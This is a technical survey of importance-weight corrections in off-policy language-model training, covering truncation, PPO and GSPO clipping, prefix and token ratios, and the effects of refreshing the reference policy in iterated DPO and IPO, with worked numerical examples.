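A few large weights can ruin an estimate, so developers usually limit them, and every way of doing so changes what the weighted average estimates. Suppose the software replaces the raw weight $w$ with a function $\phi(w) \ge 0$. Chen, Ban and Hsieh (2026), in *ReSPO*, describe this as a change of target:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[\phi(w(y))\,f(y)] = \sum_y \mu(y)\,\phi(w(y))\,f(y).$$

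Each response counts in proportion to $\mu(y)\,\phi(w(y))$, which equals $\pi_\theta(y)$ only if $\phi(w) = w$. Dividing by the average weight $Z = \mathbb{E}_\mu[\phi(w)]$ turns the sum into the average loss under the distribution $\mu\,\phi(w)/Z$. The bias is the difference between that average and the on-policy loss.

Take a prompt with four possible responses:

| Response | Generating probability | Current probability | Raw weight | Loss |
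|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.76 | 0.076 | 0.1 | 4 |
| B | 0.03 | 0.024 | 0.8 | 3 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.50 | 50 | 1 |

The on-policy loss is 1.68 and the unweighted loss is 3.54. With raw weights, the effective fraction is 0.04, almost entirely because of D, which has probability 0.5 under the current policy and 0.01 under the generating policy.

### Truncation and self-normalisation

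Truncation replaces $w$ with $\min(w, c)$. Without division by $Z$, its bias is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[f] - \mathbb{E}_\mu[\min(w,c)\,f] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[\max(0,\,1 - c/w)\,f\big].$$

With $c = 5$, D loses 90% of its contribution, a drop of 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.45, and the estimate falls from 1.68 to 1.23. For losses that are never negative, the error is always downward. More data does not remove it unless the cap rises with the size of the dataset. In return, the second moment of the truncated weights cannot exceed $c$.

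Truncation also affects the gradient. Above the cap, $\min(w,c)$ is constant, so automatic differentiation keeps the path-wise part of D's gradient, with weight 5, and drops the score-function part.

A stricter variant, masking, sets every weight above the cap to zero. In *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl*, the documentation of an open-source library for reinforcement learning on language models, Li gives 2 to 10 as typical caps for whole responses. Li recommends masking when the responses with large weights are probably garbage. Here masking would discard D, which is the best response and makes up half of what the policy writes. Li also calls truncated response weights unbiased, which is true only if no weight exceeds the cap.

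For preference pairs, capping the pair weight can give a different result from capping each response's weight. Responses A and D have a pair weight of 0.1 × 50 = 5. A cap of 5 on the pair weight leaves it unchanged, but a cap of 5 on each response's weight reduces the pair weight to 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.

Self-normalisation divides by the sum of the weights in the data:

$$\hat L = \frac{\sum_i w_i f_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

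In a batch with one of each response, D gets 95% of the total weight. Since the average weight tends to 1, $\hat L$ converges to the on-policy loss $L$. In a finite dataset its bias is about $-\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2(f-L)]/N$, which is 0.017 for 1,000 stored responses here. The main problem in small datasets is still missing responses. A set of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no D, in which case the plain weighted average is about 1.19 and the self-normalised one is about 2.35, the current policy's average loss over A, B and C alone.

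With self-normalisation, training can no longer lower the loss by making every stored response less likely by the same factor, because the normalised weights do not change. Li's guide truncates the weights before normalising them, so the estimate converges to the loss under the truncated target (2.23 in the example).

### Clipping in the style of PPO

PPO limits the objective, not the weight. Let $A$ be the advantage of a response or token, an estimate of how much better it is than expected. PPO maximises

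$$\min\big(wA,\ \mathrm{clip}(w,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

where clip moves values outside the range to its nearest end. The gradient is $wA\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ except in two cases, where it is zero: a positive advantage with $w > 1+\varepsilon$, and a negative advantage with $w < 1-\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the gradient weights are:

| Raw weight | If the response is good ($A > 0$) | If it is bad ($A < 0$) |
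|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 50 | 0 | 50 |

Clipping therefore removes a sample's gradient once the policy has raised the probability of a good response, or lowered that of a bad one, far enough. It does not cap the weight of a bad response that has become 50 times more likely. Because the effect depends on the sign of $A$ as well as on $w$, no single target distribution describes it. If the on-policy loss is the baseline in the four-response example, D is better than average and the rest are worse, so the weights after clipping are 0, 0.8, 2 and 0.

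Clipping can also turn noise into bias. Bai and colleagues consider a case where the ratio is above $1+\varepsilon$, the true advantage is zero, and estimates of $+\sigma$ and $-\sigma$ are equally likely. Clipping discards the positive estimates and keeps the negative ones, so the average coefficient is $-\sigma/2$. A related method, CISPO, clips a detached weight instead, so every sample keeps some gradient.

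Chen, Ban and Hsieh object to small ratios, which cause what they call gradient starvation. A good token with a ratio of 0.01 gets a hundredth of the update it would get at a ratio of 1, just when the policy is forgetting it. The objection applies equally to exact importance weights, since a response that the policy rarely writes should count for little in an on-policy average. For good responses, they instead use the weight $\tfrac{1+w}{2}e^{1-w}$, which gives 1.35, 1.10, 0.55 and practically 0 for the four raw weights. This reverses their order, so the method deliberately departs from the on-policy gradient. In their experiments on mathematics problems, it ended with higher training scores than the clipped baselines in all six settings, so estimating the on-policy gradient well may not be what matters most for training.

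### Flattened, relative and geometric-mean weights

Flattening raises the weight to a power $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. The target becomes proportional to $\mu^{1-\kappa}\pi_\theta^{\kappa}$, a geometric blend of the two policies, and for a fixed $\kappa$ it does not approach $\pi_\theta$ as the amount of data grows. At $\kappa = \tfrac12$ the second moment of the flattened weight is exactly 1, because the square of $\sqrt{w}$ is $w$, which has mean 1 under $\mu$. Flattening a pair's weight gives the same result as flattening each response's weight and then multiplying, since $(w\,w')^\kappa = w^\kappa w'^\kappa$.

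A relative weight compares the current policy with a mixture that contains it:

$$w_m = \frac{\pi_\theta}{m\,\pi_\theta + (1-m)\,\mu} = \frac{w}{m\,w + 1 - m}.$$

The relative weight $w_m$ never exceeds $1/m$. Chen, Ban and Hsieh derive a family of weights from different ways of averaging $\mu$ and $\pi_\theta$, and the relative weight is a limiting case of that family. It is biased when all the data come from $\mu$, much like truncation. If a share $m$ of the responses came from $\pi_\theta$, the mixture is the generating policy and $w_m$ is an exact importance weight. In the example, replacing a fifth of the stored responses with fresh ones raises the effective fraction from 0.04 to 0.33 without bias. The developer needs both policies' probabilities for every response. If both responses in a pair always come from the same policy, the denominator must mix the two policies' probabilities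 for the whole pair, not multiply two single-response mixtures.

The geometric-mean weight, $w^{1/T}$ for a response of $T$ tokens, is the average token ratio in the multiplicative sense. It is flattening with $\kappa = 1/T$. Here are all the methods side by side, assuming 200 tokens per response for the geometric mean:

| Method | A | B | C | D | D's share of the target | Limit of the normalised loss | Effective fraction |
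|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2 | 50 | 0.50 | 1.68 | 0.04 |
| Self-normalised, one of each in the batch | 0.008 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 3.78 | 0.50 | 1.68 | 0.04 |
| Truncated at 5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2 | 5 | 0.09 | 2.23 | 0.28 |
| PPO clipping, $\varepsilon = 0.3$ (gradient weights) | 0 | 0.8 | 2 | 0 | no fixed target | – | – |
| Flattened, $\kappa = \tfrac12$ | 0.32 | 0.89 | 1.41 | 7.07 | 0.11 | 2.70 | 0.39 |
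| Relative, $m = 0.2$, data from $\mu$ | 0.12 | 0.83 | 1.67 | 4.63 | 0.09 | 2.33 | 0.31 |
| Geometric mean, 200 tokens | 0.989 | 0.999 | 1.003 | 1.020 | 0.01 | 3.53 | 1.00 |
| No weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 3.54 | 1.00 |

Truncated, flattened and relative weights all make the sample usable by cutting D's share from a half to about a tenth. The geometric mean is very steady but hardly corrects anything.

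### The dispute over sequence ratios

The geometric mean became popular through group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), a reinforcement learning method from Alibaba's Qwen team. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed GSPO in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* as a replacement for GRPO, which scores each response relative to others in its group and gives every token its own ratio. They argue that a ratio based on one sampled token can't correct for a mismatch between distributions and only adds noise. Because the reward is given to the whole response, they think the ratio and clipping should apply at that level too.

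The argument about single samples is weak. Importance weighting is unbiased for any number of samples, and a response ratio also rests on one sampled response. Token ratios are flawed because they ignore how the policy reached the current prefix. GSPO does not fix this, since its geometric mean of token ratios is not the response's importance weight. *VESPO* (2026) notes that length normalisation makes the estimator biased, and Chen, Ban and Hsieh add that the strength of the correction depends on length. Two responses with the same average log-ratio get the same GSPO weight, even if one is much longer and their true weights differ exponentially.

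GSPO nevertheless performed better in the experiments. Zheng and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token through a few of its many sub-networks. After each update, about 10% of the sub-networks chosen for the same response had changed, which made the token ratios jump. GRPO needed a special procedure to converge. GSPO trained stably without it and scored higher with the same computation, even though it clipped about a hundred times as large a fraction of the tokens as GRPO did.

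That comparison changes the ratio, the unit of clipping and the clipping range at once. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested the ratio separately by keeping GSPO's clipping and deleting its weights. In a preliminary test on one mixture-of-experts model, the learning curves with and without the weights mostly overlapped, so clipping probably accounts for the difference in the earlier comparison. The overlap is unsurprising because Zheng and colleagues clip at 0.9997 and 1.0004, so any weight inside the range is within 0.04% of 1, and even the weights outside it in the table above are within 2%.

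GSPO's clipping depends on response length. Its range corresponds to raw weights between 0.94 and 1.08 for 200 tokens, and between 0.09 and 25 for 8,000 tokens. The permitted range of the log-weight grows in proportion to length, but the log-weight's standard deviation grows only with the square root of length, so for small drift GSPO tends to clip long responses less often. A fixed range for the raw response weight has the opposite fault, which Li calls the length trap. If the token weights have a geometric mean of 1.1, a 10-token response has a weight of 2.6 and a 100-token response has a weight of about 13,800, so the fixed range filters out long reasoning and keeps short answers.

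Other papers argue for finer corrections. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) objects that a shared ratio obscures which tokens deserve credit and often requires cautious clipping. *HISPO* (2026) objects that GSPO treats a whole chain of reasoning as one unit. By contrast, *ACLArena* (2026) adopts GSPO for every stage of training agents on long tasks, because GSPO suppresses outlying token ratios.

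### Ratios for the response, the prefix and the token

For a policy gradient, there is an exact alternative to weighting the whole response. The gradient of the expected reward is a sum with one term per token,

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \omega_t\,A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big],$$

and the choice of the ratio $\omega_t$ decides whether the equation holds. It can be the response ratio $r_1 r_2\cdots r_T$, the prefix ratio $r_1 \cdots r_t$ or the token ratio $r_t$. Zhang and colleagues (May 2026) call the prefix ratio the cumulative token ratio and prove that it is unbiased. The response ratio is the prefix ratio times the ratios of the later tokens, and under the generating policy the product of those later ratios averages 1 given the prefix. If $A_t$ and the score depend only on the prompt and the tokens up to $t$, the later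 ratios multiply a quantity that is already fixed. Dropping them leaves the average alone.

Dropping the other tokens' ratios also removes their noise. If each token ratio has a chi-squared divergence of 0.01 and the ratios are independent, the variance is 6.3 for the response ratio over 200 tokens, 0.64 for the prefix ratio at token 50, and 0.01 for the token ratio. This lowers the variance of each token's term, but the terms are correlated, so it does not determine the variance of their sum.

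The token ratio is steady because it isn't multiplied by the ratios of other tokens. It corrects for the choice of the current token, but leaves the earlier and later tokens distributed as they were under the generating policy. The token-level formula can also be derived as an approximation. When all ratios are near 1, their product is about $1 + \sum_t (r_t - 1)$, and the gradient of this sum is $\sum_t r_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, which is the token-level formula. In the earlier example of 200 tokens with a ratio of 1.05 each, the approximation gives 11 instead of 17,000. Li gives the bias as order $T^2\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the largest divergence between the two policies at any token.

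The proof for the prefix ratio has a condition that is easy to miss. A reward for the finished response depends on the later tokens, so it does not qualify as $A_t$. Suppose a response has two tokens. After *a* as the first token, the second is right (reward 1) or wrong (reward 0), and after *b* the reward is always 0.6. The generating policy makes every choice with probability 0.5. The current policy picks *a* with probability 0.8 and then gets the second token right with probability 0.9. The gradients for the two choices are:

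| Ratio and advantage | First token, towards *a* | Second token after *a*, towards right |
|---|---|---|
| Response ratio, final reward | +0.048 | +0.072 |
| Prefix ratio, expected reward under the current policy | +0.048 | +0.072 |
| Prefix ratio, final reward | −0.016 | +0.072 |
| Token ratio, final reward | −0.016 | +0.045 |

The last two rows have the wrong sign for the first token because the continuations in the data come from the generating policy. Starting with *a* is a good choice under the current policy, which usually continues well from there, but not under the generating policy.

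Zhang and colleagues' training method, CTPO, falls in the third row. It avoids training a separate value model by giving every token the same advantage, computed from the final reward, so the proof does not cover it. CTPO also widens the clipping range with position, to match the growing spread of the log-ratio. At token $t$, its thresholds for the log of the prefix ratio are $-0.025\sqrt{t}$ and $0.05\sqrt{t}$, so at token 400 the ratio may lie between 0.61 and 2.7. On four sets of competition problems, a 14-billion-parameter model averaged 58.8% with CTPO, 55.5% with GSPO and 54.6% with GRPO. With a fixed clipping range CTPO scored 55.7%, so nearly all of its lead over GSPO at that size came with the position-dependent clipping.

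*Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that its estimator is unbiased, but the proof assumes that token-level importance sampling is unbiased. The two-token example shows that this assumption does not hold in general.

### When token ratios keep the right optimum

A biased update can still come to rest in the right place. Bai and colleagues (October 2026) prove this for the KL-regularised reward problem, with a frozen reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the familiar solution $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(R(x,y)/\beta)$, which they call the proximal optimum. Their update multiplies each token's score by its token ratio and by

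$$R - b_t - \beta\sum_{j=t}^{T} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})},$$

where the baseline $b_t$ depends only on the prompt and the tokens before $t$. The sum is the full future KL credit: each token pays for its own log-ratio and for all later ones.

At the optimum, the log-ratio of a complete response is $R/\beta - \log Z$, with $Z$ the normalising constant for the prompt. Splitting it at token $t$ gives

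$$R - \beta\sum_{j\ge t}\log\frac{\pi^*(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})} = \beta\log Z + \beta\sum_{j<t}\log\frac{\pi^*(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}.$$

The right-hand side contains only tokens before $t$, so the reward minus the future KL cost is the same whatever continuation an old policy wrote. In the two-token example, with the generating policy as the reference and $\beta = 0.5$, the rewards are 1, 0 and 0.6, but at the optimum the reward minus the full KL cost is 0.66 for every response. The update therefore multiplies the score by a constant at each prefix. Because the token ratio makes the scores average to zero there, the expected update is zero.

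The theorem adds that no other policy has this property. The proof works backwards. At the last token there is no future, so a zero update forces the optimal choice. Once all later choices are optimal, the same argument applies one token earlier. It needs these assumptions:

- There are finitely many prompts and possible responses, each response has a fixed reward, and the reference policy and the current policy give every permitted token a positive probability.
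- The data reach every possible prefix with positive probability and can contain every permitted next token there. Several old policies may have contributed, but a single one must have written each response, and the developer must have stored its actual token probabilities.
- The network can represent the optimum, and small parameter changes can move the log-odds of every next token after every prefix independently.
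- The update is the exact average, with the complete KL sum and a baseline of the kind described. Truncating the sum, normalising rewards within a group or using a finite batch breaks the assumption.

The independence condition is the least realistic. With a vocabulary of 32,000, two-token prefixes alone have about $3 \times 10^{13}$ independent log-odds, while the models that Bai and colleagues train have at most 32 billion parameters. If the condition fails, other stationary policies may exist, but the optimum is still stationary if the network can represent it.

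Away from the optimum, the update can point in a different direction from the true gradient, and its direction depends on the source of the data. Even if the update has a unique fixed point, training may not converge to it. Bai and colleagues prove convergence separately for a tabular policy with independent logits for every prefix, assuming exact averages and infinitely small steps. Their practical algorithm, Proximal KL, bounds the KL terms and often truncates the sum, so its training runs test a variant of the update in the theorem.

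### What carries over to pairs

Truncation, flattening, self-normalisation and relative weights change the distribution over which the developer averages, so they apply to a preference loss once the pair weight replaces $w$. The results on prefix and token ratios concern rewards and do not transfer directly. In the weighted preference gradient, each token's score multiplies $\ell(h_\theta)$ or its derivative, which depend on every token of both responses. The later ratios and the other response's weight still average 1, but they are correlated with the loss, so dropping them changes the result.

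A prefix ratio would be exact for the score-function part if the developer replaced $\ell(h_\theta)$ with its average over continuations and opposing responses from the current policy. Estimating this average requires a learned value model, which adds its own errors. The path-wise part would need a similar average of the loss's derivative.

Policy-gradient code can also be misleading here. Li's guide says that theory requires a detached weight. This is right for the loss $-w A \log \pi_\theta$, where differentiating the logarithm already gives the score, but in $W\,\ell(h_\theta)$ detaching $W$ removes the score-function part of the gradient. Geometric-mean weights almost remove this part even when the software differentiates them, because differentiation turns the exponent $1/T$ into a factor. With 200-token responses, the remaining gradient is close to that of ordinary DPO or IPO on unweighted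 data.

In supervised training, too, the ratio has to fit the loss. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) weights each token's imitation loss by the product of the ratios of the tokens after it. On unfiltered data, exact weights would leave the expected loss unchanged, because each token's loss depends only on the prefix and the current token, and the later ratios average 1. They can matter in the paper's logic-game experiments because those data contain only correct answers, so the weights favour prefixes from which the current model is likely to succeed.

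The theorem of Bai and colleagues can be applied to IPO. The IPO optimum solves a KL-regularised reward problem in which the reward of $y$ is its probability of beating a response from $\mu$. A stored label, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, is an unbiased estimate of that reward if the opponent was drawn independently from $\mu$. Their update is linear in the reward, so the noise in the labels does not change its average. Under their assumptions, the update with token ratios, full future KL credit and $\beta = \tau$ would then have the IPO optimum as its only stationary policy, without pair weights. This does not work for DPO, because its optimum depends on the hidden Bradley-Terry score, and a single label is not an unbiased estimate of that score. Even for IPO, this method does not minimise the on-policy loss, because the opponents still come from $\mu$ however far the current policy moves.

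## What refreshing the reference policy changes in theory

In papers, "refreshing the reference policy" means replacing an older model with a recent copy of the current policy. A developer can do this when the current policy has moved far from the stored responses. The phrase covers three operations because "reference policy" can mean the anchor in the loss, the model that generated the stored responses, or both.

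### Moving the anchor and drawing new responses

An anchor refresh copies the current policy into $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and keeps the stored pairs. A data refresh draws new responses from the current policy, sends them to the judge and leaves $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ alone. Iterative DPO usually does both. Right after each operation, the loss and the weights look like this:

| Operation | Gap $h_\theta$ | Importance weights | New labels |
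|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor refresh | 0 for every pair | Unchanged | None |
| Data refresh | Still measured from the old anchor | 1 | One per new pair |
| Both | 0 for every pair | 1 | One per new pair |

Only new data reset the weights, because the anchor does not appear in $\pi_\theta/\mu$. Bai and colleagues split the weight of a token into two factors, and the same split works for a whole response:

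$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}.$$

An anchor refresh sets the first factor to 1, so the second factor equals the whole weight. The pair in the earlier DPO example had a gap of 3 and a pair weight of 2.72. After the refresh, the gap is 0 and the loss is back at 0.693, but the weight is still 2.72. Code that uses one model as both the anchor and the denominator would compute a weight of 1, as if the current policy had generated the old pair.

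The anchor and the responses can be refreshed on separate schedules. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, move the anchor every 160 updates and collect new responses every 8 to 128 updates. When they collect every 128 updates, the first anchor refresh comes a quarter of the way through the second batch of responses, and the rest of that batch is not regenerated. Their method doesn't use importance weights, but a weighted loss would still need the old denominator for those remaining responses. They also note that the software that generates responses may compute slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model, so even new responses can have weights slightly different from 1.

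In *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) refresh the anchor while training on data collected in advance. They train models that read images on 5,000 easy pairs, then 9,000 medium and 7,000 hard ones, and move the anchor after each stage. Each move returns the KL divergence from the anchor to zero, which they argue reduces distribution shift, but it doesn't change the distance between the policy and the models that wrote the pairs.

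Refreshing the reference policy also changes how a stored pair affects training. Once an IPO policy with $\tau = 0.1$ reaches its target gap of 5 on a pair, that pair contributes no gradient. A refresh resets the gap to 0, so the same label then pushes the policy to widen it by another 5.

### The benefit of new data

Suppose the log-weight of a response would reach a variance of 10 by the end of training without any new data. For 200-token responses, this is a standard deviation of about 0.22 per token. In the lognormal model, the effective fraction is then $e^{-10}$, or about 0.00005.

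Now divide the same training into ten stages with equal drift and collect new responses at the start of each. The weights then have to cover only one stage. If the drift is steady in one direction, every stage changes a response's log-probability by a tenth of the total, which divides the variance by 100. If the changes in different stages are independent, their variances add up to 10, so each stage has a variance of 1. The table spends 100,000 labels either all at the beginning or in ten batches of 10,000:

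| Plan | Variance at the end of a stage | Effective fraction, one response | Effective fraction, pair | Effective pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new data | 10 | 0.00005 | 0.000000002 | 0.0002 of 100,000 |
| Ten stages, steady drift | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 8,200 of 10,000 |
| Ten stages, independent changes | 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 1,400 of 10,000 |

A reward that pushes the same way in every round causes nearly steady drift, while noise in the updates behaves more like independent changes. Keeping the pair fraction above one half takes 6 stages with steady drift and 29 with independent changes.

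Refreshing the reference policy requires new labels, because nobody has judged the new responses. Spreading a fixed labelling budget over ten rounds adds no labels overall, but the first round then trains on 10,000 pairs instead of 100,000. The larger set is better at first, but once the variance of the log-weights passes about 1.15, its 100,000 old pairs are less useful than 10,000 new ones.

*TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) trains for three rounds on 12,000 examples. After each round, the current policy answers the training prompts again and a reward model scores the answers. If every example yields one new pair, the last two rounds need 24,000 new judgements, which would cost much more with human judges.

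### Keeping the earlier rounds

A developer who collects new data does not have to throw the old pairs away. One option is to divide each pair's probability by its probability under the policy that wrote it. This is unbiased, but the oldest pairs bring back the large weights that the new data were meant to avoid. A better option is to extend the mixture denominator of the relative weight to all the rounds. If $N_i$ of the $N$ pairs came from policy $\mu_i$, the weight is

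$$W_{\text{mix}}(y,y') = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{N_i}{N}\,\mu_i(y \mid x)\,\mu_i(y' \mid x)}.$$

This is the balance heuristic, which Veach and Guibas introduced in 1995. *Reusing Trajectories in Policy Gradients Enables Fast Convergence* (2025) applies it to data from several past policies. The formula gives a pair the same weight whichever policy generated it.

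Suppose a response had probability 0.001 under the first round's policy and has probability 0.2 under the second round's, which is also the current policy. With separate denominators, its weight is 200 if it came from the first round and 1 if it came from the second. With equal amounts of data from both rounds, its mixture weight is 0.2/0.1005 = 1.99 whichever round it came from.

Like the relative weight, the mixture limits the largest weight. If the current policy generated one of $m$ equal-sized rounds, no pair weight exceeds $m$. The effective sample size is then at least $N/m$, the size of the newest round, so by this measure the old pairs cannot make the estimate less precise than the new pairs alone would. *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the same limit for PPO. The limit holds at the start of each round, before the policy moves away from the newest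 data.

In exchange, every past policy has to score every pair. Ten rounds of 10,000 pairs need a million pair evaluations, and sampling already provides only 100,000 of them. The developer must also keep the old models, because they have to score responses generated in later rounds. The weights still do not correct for a change of judge.

### What happens to the tie with the starting model

Moving the anchor changes the on-policy loss itself, which importance weights leave unchanged. Chen and colleagues study the consequences using the exact IPO optimum, which multiplies the anchor's probability for each response by $\exp(p(y \succ \mu)/\tau)$. Their $\beta$ is $1/\tau$, the inverse of the usual $\beta$, so a large $\beta$ in their formulas means a weak penalty.

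Suppose a judge prefers the better of two responses 70% of the time, the data are sampled uniformly, the starting model is uniform and $\tau = 1$. Against a response drawn from the data, the better response wins 60% of the time and the other wins 40%. The optimum therefore has log-odds of 0.2, which gives the better response a probability of 0.55. With a fixed reference policy, training again on the same kind of data gives 0.55 again. If the result of each round becomes the next reference policy, every round adds 0.2 to the log-odds. After ten rounds the log-odds are 2 and the probability is 0.88.

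Sampling new responses would not change these numbers. With two responses, the win rates differ by 0.2 however the data are distributed, so the increase from 0.55 to 0.88 comes entirely from refreshing the reference policy. DPO moves faster. With $\beta = 1$, its optimum for the same judge is 0.70 after one round. Each round multiplies the odds by 7/3, so ten rounds give 0.9998.

For rewards, Zhang and Zhang state the general rule that $T$ exact rounds at penalty strength $\beta$, each anchored to the policy from the round before, give the same result as one round at $\beta/T$. Similarly, the ten IPO rounds above give the same result as a single round with $\tau = 0.1$. If the data or the rewards change between rounds, the terms from each round still sum. Li and colleagues describe their final policy as approximately the starting model tilted by the sum of the rewards from all stages.

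A developer can easily miss that the policy is no longer anchored to the starting model. In the two-response example, the KL divergence from the latest anchor never exceeds 0.005, while the divergence from the starting model grows from 0.005 to 0.33. In the exact theory, refreshing the anchor moves the policy along the same path as lowering $\tau$ with a fixed anchor. If true quality peaks on that path, enough refreshes will pass the peak. Developers therefore have to tune the number of rounds as they would the penalty strength, unless new labels change the direction of training.

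Bai and colleagues deliberately allow this cumulative movement. Their rewards come from checking mathematical answers, so a poor response is less likely to score highly than it would be with a preference judge.

A developer can also move the anchor part of the way. Chen and colleagues use the mixture

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}^{(t)} \propto \pi_t^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\alpha},$$

where $\alpha = 0$ keeps the starting model and $\alpha = 1$ is a full refresh. In the two-response example, each round multiplies the previous log-odds by $\alpha$ and adds 0.2:

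| $\alpha$ | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 1 |

With a fixed data distribution, a partial refresh therefore ends at the same policy as a fixed anchor with penalty strength $\tau(1-\alpha)$. Setting $\alpha = 0.9$ makes the effective penalty for moving away from the starting model ten times weaker, but does not remove it.

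### Oscillation under cyclic preferences

Chen and colleagues also let the data change. In round $t$, the responses come from $\mu_t = \lambda\pi_t + (1-\lambda)\pi_0$, a mixture of the current policy and a fixed source. Refreshing only the anchor corresponds to $\alpha = 1$, $\lambda = 0$, refreshing only the data to $\alpha = 0$, $\lambda = 1$, and refreshing both to $\alpha = \lambda = 1$.

Their Proposition 12 concerns three responses that beat each other in a circle, each with probability $\tfrac12 + a$. The starting model and the fixed source are uniform. The uniform policy is a resting point, as in the earlier three-response example, but it is unstable if

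$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\tau^2} > 1.$$

A policy that starts slightly away from uniform then circles around the uniform policy without settling. This happens because making response A more likely also makes A more common among the opponents, which favours whatever beats A.

With 90% preferences ($a = 0.4$) and $\tau = 1$, refreshing both the anchor and the data makes a small imbalance grow by 2.6% per round. The imbalance completes a cycle in about 28 rounds, roughly doubling in that time. Setting $\alpha = 0.9$ is enough to make it die out. With a fixed anchor and new data each round, the oscillation appears only when $\tau$ is below about 0.23. Refreshing only the anchor does not cause oscillation in this example, because every response still wins half its comparisons under uniform sampling. Chen and colleagues write that $\alpha = 1$ is always unstable here, but their condition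 also requires $\lambda > 0$.

For DPO, the term with $a^2$ is 16 times as large, because the logistic curve has a slope of only ¼ at zero, so a given preference margin corresponds to a larger score difference. In the same example, with a fixed anchor and fully on-policy data, DPO becomes unstable once $\beta$ in its usual meaning falls below about 0.92, and many DPO experiments use 0.1.

Theorem 13 gives settings that guarantee convergence for any preferences and any starting policy with full support:

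$$\alpha + \frac{\lambda}{2\tau}\,\|P - \tfrac12\|_2 < 1.$$

$P$ is the table of preference probabilities, and the norm measures how far it is from indifference. In the circular example at $\tau = \lambda = 1$, the condition guarantees convergence for $\alpha$ below 0.65, although the uniform policy only becomes unstable at about 0.97. For $K$ responses the norm can be as large as $(K-1)/2$, so the condition can become much harder to satisfy when there are many responses. The corresponding DPO theorem is much stricter. With four responses, a uniform source and $\lambda = 0.5$, it requires $\beta$ above 128 even with a fixed anchor. Nobody trains with a penalty that strong, so the theorem is useful for showing that stable settings exist, not for choosing one.

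### Collapse onto one response

Consistent preferences cause a different problem. Theorem 14 assumes strong transitivity: the responses have a ranking, and the judge prefers a response over a distant rival at least as strongly as over a nearer one. Bradley-Terry preferences have this property. Chen and colleagues also require neighbours in the ranking to have different win probabilities against at least one opponent. With full anchor refreshes, the probability of the top response then tends to 1, and the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out it is, falls towards zero.

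For $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ below 1, the policy never collapses completely. The theorem states that the top response eventually has a probability of at least

$$1 - \left[\exp\!\left(\frac{\lambda\,\delta}{2\tau(1-\alpha)}\right) - 1\right]^{-1}.$$

Here $\delta$ is $1-\lambda$ times the smallest difference in win rate between neighbours in the ranking, measured against the fixed source. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the bound approaches 1 too.

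Two details of this bound need correcting. First, the factor $\lambda$ in the exponent does not appear in the update rule from which the bound should follow. This factor suggests that collapse requires on-policy data, but the two-response example collapses under uniform sampling, and the DPO version of the theorem has no such factor. Second, the proof omits the starting model's preferences. Suppose the starting model gives the better of two responses log-odds of −10, with $\tau = 0.02$, $\alpha = 0$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. The formula gives a lower bound of 0.60, but the update rule converges to 0.50. The bound is guaranteed only if the starting model does not favour worse responses.

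The same omission affects Chen and colleagues' practical argument that a more diverse starting model cannot prevent concentration because repeated rounds dilute its influence. In their update rule, the starting log-odds keep their full weight. The preference term can outgrow them, and does so without limit when $\alpha = 1$, but with a partial refresh the choice of starting model still matters.

Their experiments apply the update formulas to tables of preferences, without training a language model. The data come from HelpSteer, a public set of 35,331 responses that people scored on five attributes, such as helpfulness and verbosity. For each prompt, they took four responses, picked a random attribute for every pair and turned the score difference into a preference probability. This produced 4,924 strongly transitive tables and 118 cyclic ones. Over 3,000 rounds, a larger $\alpha$ or a weaker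 penalty on average increased oscillation in the cyclic tables and lowered final entropy in the transitive ones.

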